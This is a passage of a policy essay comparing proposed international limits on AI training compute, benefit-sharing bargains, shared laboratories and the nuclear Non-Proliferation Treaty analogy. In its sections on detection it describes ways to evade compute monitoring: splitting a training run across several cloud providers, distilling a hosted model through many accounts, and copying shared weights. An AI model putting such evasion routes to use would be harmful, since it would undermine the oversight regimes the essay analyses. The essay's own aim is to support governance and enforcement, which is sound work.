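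| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation above 10²¹ | Good-faith cooperation on distributing benefits | Governments report on themselves; an agency awaits negotiation | Reports to the UN Security Council about suspected dangerous projects |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | Presumed approval for chip purchases; continued use of existing models | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body | No chip sales; sanctions or force against dangerous projects |

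Negotiators could write a more specific promise than any of these. Belfield notes that France's national AI commission recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. A recipient could hold a government to figures like these and work out whether they covered what it gave up under a limit.

Much of what the proposals offer is permission to buy chips. This is valuable to a government with money and plans for large data centres. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as big chip importers that might resent losing access. Permission is worth much less to Malawi, which can't afford the chips. Ordinary sales don't count as benefit sharing, so permission to buy qualifies only if it comes with a subsidy or other help.

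Offering permission may still be sensible, since the countries best placed to use it also have the most to lose from a limit. But it gives poorer countries little reason to provide port inspections or political support. Of these schemes, only O'Keefe's requires rich members to pay for poorer members' benefits. Scher and colleagues' draft does spare developing states the cost of the coalition's regular budget, which the members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, would fund.

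A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. A ceiling left at 10²⁴ would then allow models about as capable as those at which Belfield's checks now begin, and his threshold is also meant to rise. To keep their ceiling from weakening, Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train or more capable.

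Under this research ban, members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research, a burden that a count of FLOP does not measure. A university in Nairobi could study AI for drug discovery or climate modelling, which the draft encourages, but its computer scientists could not work on better ways to train general models. A country that wanted technological self-determination might mind the ban more than a compute limit it had no means of reaching.

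### When a promised benefit would cross the limit

Suppose a frontier state has promised to help a developing state train a model in its national language, and the engineers want to use 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would have to show their code and data to the coalition's technical body, use only techniques on an approved list and wait for the American and Chinese inspectors to sign off. Under the compute-cap treaty, their own government would have to require them to show that they follow its safety rules. Belfield's threshold is 200 times higher, so his checks wouldn't apply.

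Now suppose the engineers need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Belfield's scheme would still not restrict them, but both drafts that set a ceiling would forbid the run. The frontier state would then have to break its promise or find an exception.

The compute-cap treaty bars parties from transferring or using any system above its compute ceiling. The benefits they distribute under Article VII can therefore come only from systems below the ceiling, at least until the parties revise it.

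Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the technical body may authorise exceptions, even above the ceiling, for safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Exceptions depend on whether the project is safe, so a frontier state could not win one merely by pointing to a promise. Under another clause, if inspectors cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, even if they were doing useful work.

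However, the phrase "other activities" is broad, and a director-general who wanted to keep members happy could interpret it generously. The United States and China could each veto exceptions, which is a strong protection as long as one of them opposes them. If both had made promises to client states, each might let the other's exceptions through, and no third country could block them.

Belfield takes the mandate for his proposed agency almost word for word from the IAEA's statute. The agency would spread the benefits of frontier AI while ensuring, "so far as it is able", that nobody develops or deploys the technology unsafely. The mandate doesn't rank these duties, so an official deciding whether to delay the opening of a promised computing centre for another inspection could cite it in support of either choice.

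Technology might prevent some of these conflicts. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, at least with the methods of 2025. Belfield suggests that manufacturers could limit how fast chips communicate, and governments could then export these chips to countries they wouldn't trust with ordinary ones. A developing state could use them to run medical and translation software for millions of people but would struggle to join them into a cluster for training a frontier model. He also describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps renewing a digital certificate. This would help if a recipient left the agreement but kept the hardware, although it would also make the recipient's hospitals dependent on a foreign government's goodwill.

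O'Keefe writes that benefits must both empower the recipient and survive its defection. These aims conflict, and he says the scheme may depend on finding tools that achieve both, but he leaves their design to others. Drafters could at least decide in advance what the recipient gets if a benefit turns out to be unlawful. A clause might require the giver to make up any shortfall in cash, which would be 4 in the invented example. Frontier states would then have no reason to raise the ceiling just to keep their promise, but they would have to set aside money for a bill of unknown size.

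### Who makes the rules

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that it divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. Belfield expects the same complaint about his chip agreement. He replies that American export controls already restrict advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to earn access. This is a fair answer for countries that the controls already keep from buying chips, but countries that can buy them freely would see the agreement as a new restriction, which they could avoid by accepting its terms.

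The objection is stronger against the draft by Scher and colleagues. A developing state could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the governing council could ignore them. Amendments would take effect for everyone once the council's members agreed. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that a small council can react quickly when the technology changes, and that the United States and China would have an outsized say under any arrangement.

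Another argument for denying beneficiary governments a vote is that it helps stop access from loosening the limits. Under this draft, a government that accepts a data centre and later wants a higher ceiling can't vote for one. But the lack of a vote also makes the regime hard to call legitimate.

Trager and colleagues, by contrast, would put both frontier and other states on the board of the organisation they propose. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to say which benefits they would find attractive and to help shape the whole package from the start. Governments that help write a limit may defend it more willingly, but they may also make it looser, especially if their own companies hope to train larger models.

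### Why would frontier states pay?

A frontier state that controls the chips might question why it should give anything away. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly every country into an agreement anyway. Trager and colleagues see a large market with consistent rules as the reward.

O'Keefe argues that generosity would compensate members for the burden of regulation and would also serve the United States' interest in offering poorer countries an attractive alternative to development programmes led by China. He admits that funding has been a persistent problem for arms-control bodies and that states may be no more generous in future.

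O'Keefe's argument is strongest when China is outside the coalition, since a developing state could then seek technology from China. But China's absence also weakens the threat of exclusion. He concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his scheme unless China joined. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging supply chain already produced some notable AI chips.

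Frontier states therefore have the most reason to be generous when a major AI builder stays outside the limit, which is also when the limit protects least. If China and the United States both joined, they could set a much stricter limit, but a developing state would have fewer places to take its business and less bargaining power.

Exclusion is also a weaker threat to poor countries than it seems. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, non-members could not buy AI chips, but they could still rent monitored computing power in member countries over the internet. That may be enough for a government that was never going to buy chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could also cut non-members off from rented chips and AI models, but Barrett's doubts about severe trade restrictions would then apply.

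### Uranium and software

Software is easier to copy and hide than uranium, which weakens the comparison with nuclear technology, but Belfield argues that frontier training requires a lot of physical infrastructure. In 2024 he cited a projection that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. The supply chain is also narrow. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

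He acknowledges that his case depends on training continuing to need huge data centres. Better algorithms, or methods that spread training across many small sites, would weaken it. O'Keefe points out that chips also have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. An inspector who finds a thousand AI chips must still work out what their owner does with them, whereas finding undeclared enriched uranium is itself good reason for alarm.

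Even if Belfield is right about training, his reply doesn't cover the finished model, which he accepts may be intangible. This matters particularly for benefit sharing because models are among the main things a frontier state might share. A recipient could open every data centre to inspectors and still let someone copy a shared model's weights onto a few hard drives. Hosted access avoids this risk, but the provider must then monitor how people use the model. Scher and colleagues warn that checking for dangerous uses of an existing model is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. In 2025 they thought existing models probably couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence, but they expected monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved.

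## Can a joint laboratory or shared computing give access without breaching the limit?

Monitoring is easier when the most powerful models stay at one well-guarded site. Several proposals would have countries build or run advanced AI together and share what it produces. Many are named after CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, but they differ greatly. Only one of the plans below would limit what everyone else may build.

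### What CERN shares

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could match American or Soviet physics alone. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens, board members of the European AI laboratory confederation CAIRNE, list the reasons for CERN's success. A treaty secures public funding for decades, and each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. The equipment is concentrated in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own institutions.

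CERN's members share the costs, time on the machines and the results, many of which CERN publishes. This spreads little that is dangerous, because nobody can take a collider away and papers on the Higgs boson have no use as weapons. An AI laboratory's most valuable product, though, is a trained model, which anyone with access to the files can copy. Publishing results as CERN does could give away what the limit restricts.

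CERN also forbids nothing. Any country that can afford a collider may build one, and nothing on Hoos and Irgens's list would prevent it.

### An open research centre

The plans most like CERN are for open research centres. The European Commission's scientific advisers have proposed a facility where academics would get the computing power and data to use AI in their research. Science|Business reported complaints that the idea was too narrow and too spread out across Europe, and that it lacked a concrete budget. Hoos and Irgens want a single large centre instead, mainly so that Europe depends less on American companies.

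Neither plan sets a limit. Countries outside Europe would get whatever the researchers published, as they do from CERN, and perhaps some visiting posts. That could help a university in Nairobi, but it gives Kenya's government no reason to accept inspections, because Kenya would get the papers anyway.

### A pool of computers

The Commission itself has put more effort into shared computing. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN" (quoted in *CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations). The plan that followed in April 2025 proposed "gigafactories" of around 100,000 advanced chips each, where researchers could train and adapt frontier models (AIwire, 2025). Hoos and Irgens object that a series of supercomputers has little in common with CERN.

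A gigafactory could quickly breach a strict limit. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 such chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues in about seven hours. They would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, where Belfield's checks begin.

The EU has already chosen a project that would probably break the stricter rule. In February 2026 its supercomputing body offered one winning team up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for a year to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The winner, a consortium called EUROPA, plans a model with more than 400 billion parameters and will make it openly available (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*).

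Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Some of the largest known datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens. A model that used all 400 billion parameters on every token would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, but even a model that used a tenth would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the ceiling.

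A newer plan combines a pool with a research centre. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). A public consortium would own a non-profit laboratory and supply it with computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The French presidency valued the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, much of it in computing time and engineering help from companies. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year for five years. If the chips were H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 1% of one year's hours.

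The laboratory is to begin work in 2027, Super Express reported in *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI*. Its founders say they favour open science but have not yet decided on what terms it will publish its models. Those terms matter more to a benefit-sharing bargain than the budget does, because open publication would give every country the models without requiring anything in return.

A shared computing pool can be compatible with a limit. Its operator already decides which jobs run, so it could refuse any job above the ceiling, and inspectors would have one set of records to check. Dennis and colleagues suggest admitting users partly according to where they are and whether their work would benefit low- and middle-income countries. A treaty could add compliance with the limit to those criteria. The European pools, by contrast, are meant to help Europe build its own frontier models.

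They also don't serve developing states. Even Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, may be left out of the gigafactories. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). EFAI is open to further states, but that doesn't reserve machine time for a developing state such as Malawi.

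### A laboratory with a locked wing

*Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations published in early 2025, proposes a partly open institution. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, roughly thirty times what EFAI has announced for its first phase. The institution would spread less sensitive projects among partners across Europe. It would almost always keep in-house any work that could help someone make weapons, with very little outside collaboration.

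The institution would give access to its models in one of three ways, depending on the danger. It would publish the weights of relatively safe models. If publishing the weights were too risky, it would license them to approved companies in exchange for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers, where customers would pay to use them.

These rules apply only to the institution's own models, so an outside company could publish the kind of model the institution had restricted. The voting members would initially be EU and neighbouring states, with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as likely partners. The think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls benefit sharing one of four critical features, but the blueprint discusses sharing revenue among member countries. A developing state could download the safest models and might buy hosted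 access to the others, much as it can from a company.

### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a limit under which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would order cloud companies to block any other training run above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold would fall over time as training methods improved. Members would also track AI chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out of the consortium or broke its rules. Narrow systems, such as tools for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, would continue as before.

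In the invented example, the giver could lawfully deliver only part of what it had promised. MAGIC addresses this problem by allowing one laboratory to work above the ceiling, so members could receive a new drug design from a model that none of them may train.

Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but only a few to take part in the most advanced research. Members outside the laboratory would first receive scientific results, such as those from successors to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MAGIC would check each result for danger before releasing it. Sharing these results with another country costs almost nothing, so including everyone is easy. If MAGIC later built general-purpose systems that it judged safe, members would also share the economic gains. A footnote suggests a possible "compute bank" that would let members use computing power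 remotely while its operators monitored how they used it.

For a developing state, the timing is less attractive than the promised benefits. The ban would start at once, while the larger benefits would depend on research that might fail. MAGIC would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and would stop if it could not show that they were safe. The proposal has no formula for dividing the gains and no voting rules, although Hausenloy and colleagues say membership would give otherwise sidelined states real influence over AI.

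The laboratory would also lack much of what makes CERN useful to its smaller members. Its scientists would work in separate compartments under threat of prison for disclosing secrets, and they could not take similar AI jobs after leaving. A Kenyan engineer could not go home from MAGIC and teach what she had learned, as a Kenyan physicist can after working at CERN. Even safety research might have to stay secret, because a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful.

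Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. They suggest national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries could come first. A single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would be extraordinarily powerful, so its host and largest funders would have to persuade everyone else that they would not take it over, and publishing protein structures would not be enough to do that.

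### Buying access together

Instead of building a joint laboratory, a group of countries could buy access together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* calls this a Frontier AI Collaborative. It would resemble Gavi, which buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. The Collaborative could pay companies for access to their models, fund versions suited to neglected languages, set affordable prices, and train people to use the technology. The paper also proposes a separate AI Safety Project, which is modelled on CERN.

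Buying models places no limit on anyone, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests offering membership to countries that join a separate agreement, such as one requiring stricter regulation or restricting military AI. This is a simple benefit-sharing bargain, and unlike MAGIC, it could begin with models that companies already sell.

The Collaborative's task gets harder as its ambitions grow. A crop-disease tool in Swahili is safe to distribute but won't affect the balance between great powers. The Collaborative might also hold systems strong enough to reassure countries that feared falling behind, or to defend their power grids. Such systems could be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* leaves open whether the Collaborative could find a workable compromise between sharing them and preventing their misuse.

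### Comparing the forms of access

The laboratory's charter matters less to the limit than what the recipient actually receives and how much control over it the giver keeps.

| What the recipient gets | Gain to the recipient | Can the giver withdraw it? | How would anyone notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished application, such as a tool for reading X-rays | Useful at once, but for one purpose | Yes if the provider hosts it; hard once installed | Unusual use shows in the provider's records; an installed copy leaves none |
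| Hosted access to a general model | Many uses; local firms can build services on it | Yes, within hours | The provider can screen requests and suspend accounts; it may miss harmful work split into innocent-looking requests |
| An older or narrow model to keep | Works offline; local engineers can adapt it | No | Probably only if someone reports it or harm occurs |
| Computing for running models | Services for many people; sensitive data can stay in the country | Yes if rented; only by seizure or built-in controls if the chips are on site | Chips begin to work together in large groups for long periods |
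| Computing for training models | Models in local languages, and engineers who can build more | Future time, yes; the trained model and the skills, no | Large, long jobs show in the operator's records; split jobs are harder to spot |
| Open weights of an advanced model | The most freedom, with no fee or permission | No | Usually only after someone has misused it |

Hosted access preserves control well, but its value depends heavily on price. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through its provider's API cost about $18 a month, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A frontier state could subsidise the service at little risk to the limit, and prices per token were falling quickly. But a subsidy would not help people who are offline, and only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023.

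Even when the provider hosts the model, a customer can collect its answers and use them to train an imitation outside the provider's control. The provider might notice millions of systematic queries from one account, but would have more trouble if they were spread across a thousand accounts. A treaty could treat mass copying of outputs as a breach, but the provider would then have to monitor its customers more closely, and a health ministry may not want a foreign company doing that.

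Sharing computing for running models also carries risk. Dennis and colleagues cite evidence that some models do better at mathematics and reasoning when they use more computing on each question. A country could therefore get more out of a permitted model without training anything. A ceiling on training runs would not cover this, so the treaty would need a separate rule for very large jobs that run existing models.

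Governments that want technological self-determination would most value the capacity to train AI models, which is also the hardest benefit to fit under a strict limit. Dennis and colleagues point out that large amounts of computing may be of limited use to a country that lacks engineers, and that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. A package of scholarships, local jobs and a modest cluster might help such a country more than a big data centre. It would also make the country better able to train larger models later, which is one of the routes to looser limits described earlier.

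How the cluster is offered affects what users can do with it and how easily the provider can restrict it. Some cloud companies rent out the hardware directly, so customers can run almost any software on it. Others rent a prepared platform with tools for particular tasks, which is easier for a small firm to use and for the provider to restrict. But a research group trying to design a model for a neglected language might find that the tools don't allow what it needs.

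### How a provider could spot a forbidden training run

A cloud provider can often recognise a large training run without reading the customer's data. Training usually ties hundreds or thousands of chips together for days or weeks, and the chips constantly exchange updates. Running a finished model takes smaller groups of chips that work separately, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity. The provider can compare these patterns with the customer's declared use.

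The computing provider also has billing records of the chip-hours used. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on this kind of record and say that cloud providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons. On the same assumption about H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, for example 1,000 chips for 29 days. The same run would take about five years on the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

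A customer who wanted to hide a run could rent 200 chips from each of five companies. Spreading training over several sites is slower and harder, but each company would see only a fifth of the work. To catch this, the companies would have to verify their customers' identities and compare records across borders. They would also have to handle false alarms, because weather forecasting can also keep many chips busy together.

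In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues wrote that providers could classify workloads to protect a sharing scheme, but that is not evidence that providers do so reliably. The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. If the recipient owns the data centre, the provider may be the government that the treaty is supposed to check.

Controls built into the chips might help enforce the limit. Belfield describes slower connections and renewable certificates, and designers could also give chips rules that can be updated as people learn more about the risks. Dennis and colleagues said such mechanisms still needed substantial research into whether they would work and what harm they might do. They were writing about future designs, so chips delivered earlier would not have the controls. A state that shipped 10,000 ordinary chips in the hope of adding controls later would need inspectors in the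 meantime.

### Many small risks

A form of access can look safe in one country and be unsafe in fifty. Suppose a frontier state gives copies of a restricted model to 50 governments, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy to a thief. (These numbers are invented.) If the risks are independent, the chance that all 50 copies stay safe for a year is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Over five years it rises to about 92%. With ten recipients instead of 50, the yearly figure would be just under 10%.

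In practice, the risks would not be fully independent. If every recipient used the same security software, one flaw could expose all the copies at once. This shared risk makes a year without any leak more likely than the formula implies, but a year with a leak would be much worse. The 1% is also only an average, and a thief would look for the weakest site.

The same arithmetic is much less alarming for hosted access. If each of 50 ministries had a 1% chance per year of losing control of its account, there would still be about a 39% chance each year that at least one did. But the provider could close the account, and the thief would not have the model's weights, which nobody can take back once they are stolen.

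The best argument for a laboratory like MAGIC is that sharing its results with more countries doesn't raise the risk of theft. If one site has a 1% risk each year, that risk stays at 1% however many countries receive the results. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, to allow more variety in research. Nine sites with the same security would have a combined yearly risk of about 9%. But a central laboratory would hold more dangerous models than a ministry would and attract more capable thieves, so it would need far better security just to keep the expected harm equal.

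### Tiers of access in practice

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave different users different levels of hosted access. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level on its own scale of cyber risk. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

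This arrangement lets a company sell most of a model's benefits while withholding one dangerous capability, which is roughly what a benefit-sharing bargain needs. As long as the refusals work and the weights stay secret, a hospital in Lilongwe could use Astra to summarise patient records without anyone in Malawi gaining a tool for attacking computer networks.

The restricted capabilities can also be valuable for defence. An electricity company in Ghana needs much the same skill to find weaknesses in its own systems as an attacker does. If only American companies and agencies qualify for the upper tier, the restriction leaves Ghana's grid easier to attack than their systems. A bargain could reserve places in that tier for defenders in recipient countries, with checks on who they are and which systems they test. OpenAI currently decides who qualifies, and no treaty gives Ghana a right to apply.

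### How soon others catch up

Restricting a model matters less if anyone can soon download an equally good one. Dennis and colleagues judged in early 2025 that the best open models were relatively close to the best closed ones. A gap remained in September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

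A 12-point difference doesn't translate directly into months, and the gap in a dangerous skill such as hacking may be larger or smaller than the average gap across many tasks. But the cost of catching up has tended to fall quickly as training methods improve and chips get cheaper. OpenAI used an estimated $78 million worth of computing to train GPT-4. If costs fall tenfold every two years, the rate given in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the same performance would cost about $8 million after two years and less than $1 million after four.

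The delay also determines what an offer of an older model is worth. Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a year. A subsidised closed model that is six months behind the frontier would be better than anything the recipient could download. One that is eighteen months behind would be worse than a free alternative, so it would give a government little reason to accept inspections unless the offer also covered the cost of running it. Frontier states that share only models old enough to be safe may therefore have nothing to bargain with.

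A leak also does less damage if a model as capable as the stolen one would soon have been published anyway. The main harm is then that dangerous users get the capability a year early, which could still matter a great deal if defenders needed that year to repair vulnerable software.

If a strict limit on all frontier states meant that nobody could train or publish a model above the ceiling, open-weight developers could no longer catch up by building larger models, and hosted access to a restricted system would keep its value for longer. Better training methods could still help models under the ceiling narrow the gap. Some models above the stricter ceiling, such as DeepSeek-R1, are already free to download.

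## Did the nuclear bargain restrain the bomb or spread the means to build it?

Governments that built the first nuclear reactors wanted to share reactors, fuel and training with other countries, but some of the same equipment and skills could help a recipient build a bomb. The AI proposals that copy nuclear treaties assume that sharing helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Political scientists disagree about whether it did, partly because they have measured different things.

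### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

After the Second World War the United States tried to keep its nuclear knowledge secret, but the Soviet Union and Britain built bombs anyway. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation.

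The IAEA began work in 1957 under a statute that required it both to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to guard against military ones. A country could get help without renouncing nuclear weapons. Safeguards at that time covered only specified materials, equipment and buildings (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, 2025). A government could therefore accept inspectors at an imported reactor and run a home-built one without them.

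The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, set much tougher terms. Five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their nuclear weapons. Every other member had to renounce them and accept safeguards meant to stop it from diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty's members agreed to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

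Article IV contains the promise of help. Its first paragraph protects members' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they obey the ban on weapons. The second commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information. Members that are able must also help develop peaceful applications, with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world".

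According to *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026), several non-nuclear states proposed amendments to the draft treaty that would have spelled out a right to fuel-making technology and an obligation to supply nuclear fuel. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the negotiating committee, drafted the text together and decided jointly how to answer such proposals. The final treaty contains neither provision.

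Fuel-making was the sensitive part of the bargain because it is the civilian activity closest to building a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it further for a weapon. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a bomb. The treaty doesn't mention either process, but it generally permits both as long as inspectors can check them and nobody uses the product for weapons.

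### Does Article IV oblige anyone to supply?

Suppliers say Article IV does not oblige them to share every technology. Ford (2005), then a US State Department official, argued in *NPT Article IV*, a speech to that year's review conference, that the words "fullest possible" acknowledge that cooperation may have limits. He said that no member has to provide any particular technology to another, and that a supplier should refuse if it thinks its help would encourage proliferation. Goodman adds that during the negotiations the United States told other governments the clause would not override its patents, export controls or other laws.

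Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, most of them developing states, regularly argue instead that the clause entitles them to training, research and equipment without discrimination, and obliges suppliers to facilitate exchange. Some also object to treating fuel-making as a "sensitive" category, since the treaty makes no such distinction.

Goodman's evidence is mostly American, and he spent 30 years in the State Department. He argues that American statements about the text's meaning are authoritative because the two superpowers wrote it. A government that signed because of the published words might reply that it never agreed to the drafters' private understanding. Still, the suppliers have the stronger argument on the narrow legal question. Article IV contains no amount, date or list of items, so it is hard to say what a supplier must deliver to comply.

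Developing states have cited the vague promise in Article IV against suppliers for half a century, although no supplier has had to hand over a centrifuge because of it. The benefit-sharing clause in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is similarly vague. The nuclear record suggests that such a clause could do little to deliver benefits and still give recipients a lasting grievance.

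### India's test and the tighter rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water to run it. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes.

India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its test reflected a failure of the looser arrangements that preceded the treaty. The suppliers had accepted India's promise about particular items, but India remained free to build a bomb by other means, and the suppliers had no effective remedy when it broke that promise.

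Supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1977. The rules go beyond the treaty's requirements. They cover dual-use equipment, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and are especially strict about enrichment and reprocessing. Most major suppliers also began to demand that recipients join non-proliferation agreements, according to *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019).

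In this case, frontier countries tightened control considerably despite the promise of access, but they did so among themselves and outside the treaty. Amending the treaty would have been almost impossible. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that an amendment needs ratification by a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's governing board. Even then, it does not bind a state that refuses to ratify it.

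Developing states had no vote on the suppliers' rules, and many still resent them. China, although a member of the suppliers' group, introduced resolutions on peaceful uses and international security that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024, each time with more support. Critics used the debates to argue against export controls.

Goodman sees little evidence that the controls have deprived anyone of their rights. Six countries used nuclear power in 1968, and 31 do today. The IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. These totals weaken the claim that suppliers abandoned their side of the bargain. But they can't show whether a particular country lost a reactor or a laboratory because a supplier distrusted its government, which is the usual complaint.

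### Did peaceful aid lead to weapons programmes?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme, and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

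A country that has run a research reactor for ten years already has physicists, technicians and a place for them to work. If a neighbour then becomes hostile, the country's leaders can start a weapons programme at lower cost and with a better chance of success than leaders who have to begin from nothing. This can happen even if the country had no plans for a weapon when it asked for the reactor.

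However, a government that already wanted a bomb would also have had good reason to sign cooperation agreements, in which case the ambition came before the aid. A statistical model can control for visible threats such as a recent war, but not for a prime minister's private intentions. An agreement is also a poor measure of how much help arrived, since one may lead to a power station and another to a few visits by scientists.

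Another difficulty is that very few countries have built bombs. Only seven built their first between 1950 and 2000: Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. None had renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty when it did so. Fuhrmann's two case studies, India and Pakistan, have never joined the treaty. His evidence is therefore more informative about the effects of sharing technology with countries that have kept the right to build weapons than with countries that have accepted a limit and let inspectors in.

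Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers a much narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance: weapons designs, large amounts of bomb-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. He finds that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, because it let them skip the hardest steps. France gave Israel this kind of help, and China gave it to Pakistan. These transfers are strong evidence about which technology is dangerous, but they were not rewards for giving up the bomb. Both suppliers were outside the treaty at the time and had strategic reasons for helping.

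Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow come closer to testing the bargain itself in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which studies the technical-cooperation projects that the IAEA has supported since 1972. These include work on health and agriculture as well as reactors and fuel. They find that aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle is linked to weapons programmes. As with Fuhrmann's study, the aid may not have caused the programmes, since a government that secretly wanted weapons would naturally ask for fuel-cycle projects. Even so, such a request would be a useful warning sign to an agency that was looking for one.

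These studies disagree about how much help is safe. A supplier can avoid most of the danger by refusing fuel-cycle aid while still funding cancer clinics if Brown and Kaplow are right, but even scholarships in nuclear physics carry some risk if Fuhrmann is right.

Nicholas Miller also questions the link in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also attracts attention from foreign governments, which makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect, and gives those governments supplies they can cut off. A country that gets much of its electricity from imported reactor fuel has more to lose from sanctions than one with no reactors. Miller studies energy programmes rather than aid, so his results do not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, but they suggest that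 dependence on a supplier can restrain a recipient even as its skills improve.

### Did the offer persuade states to join?

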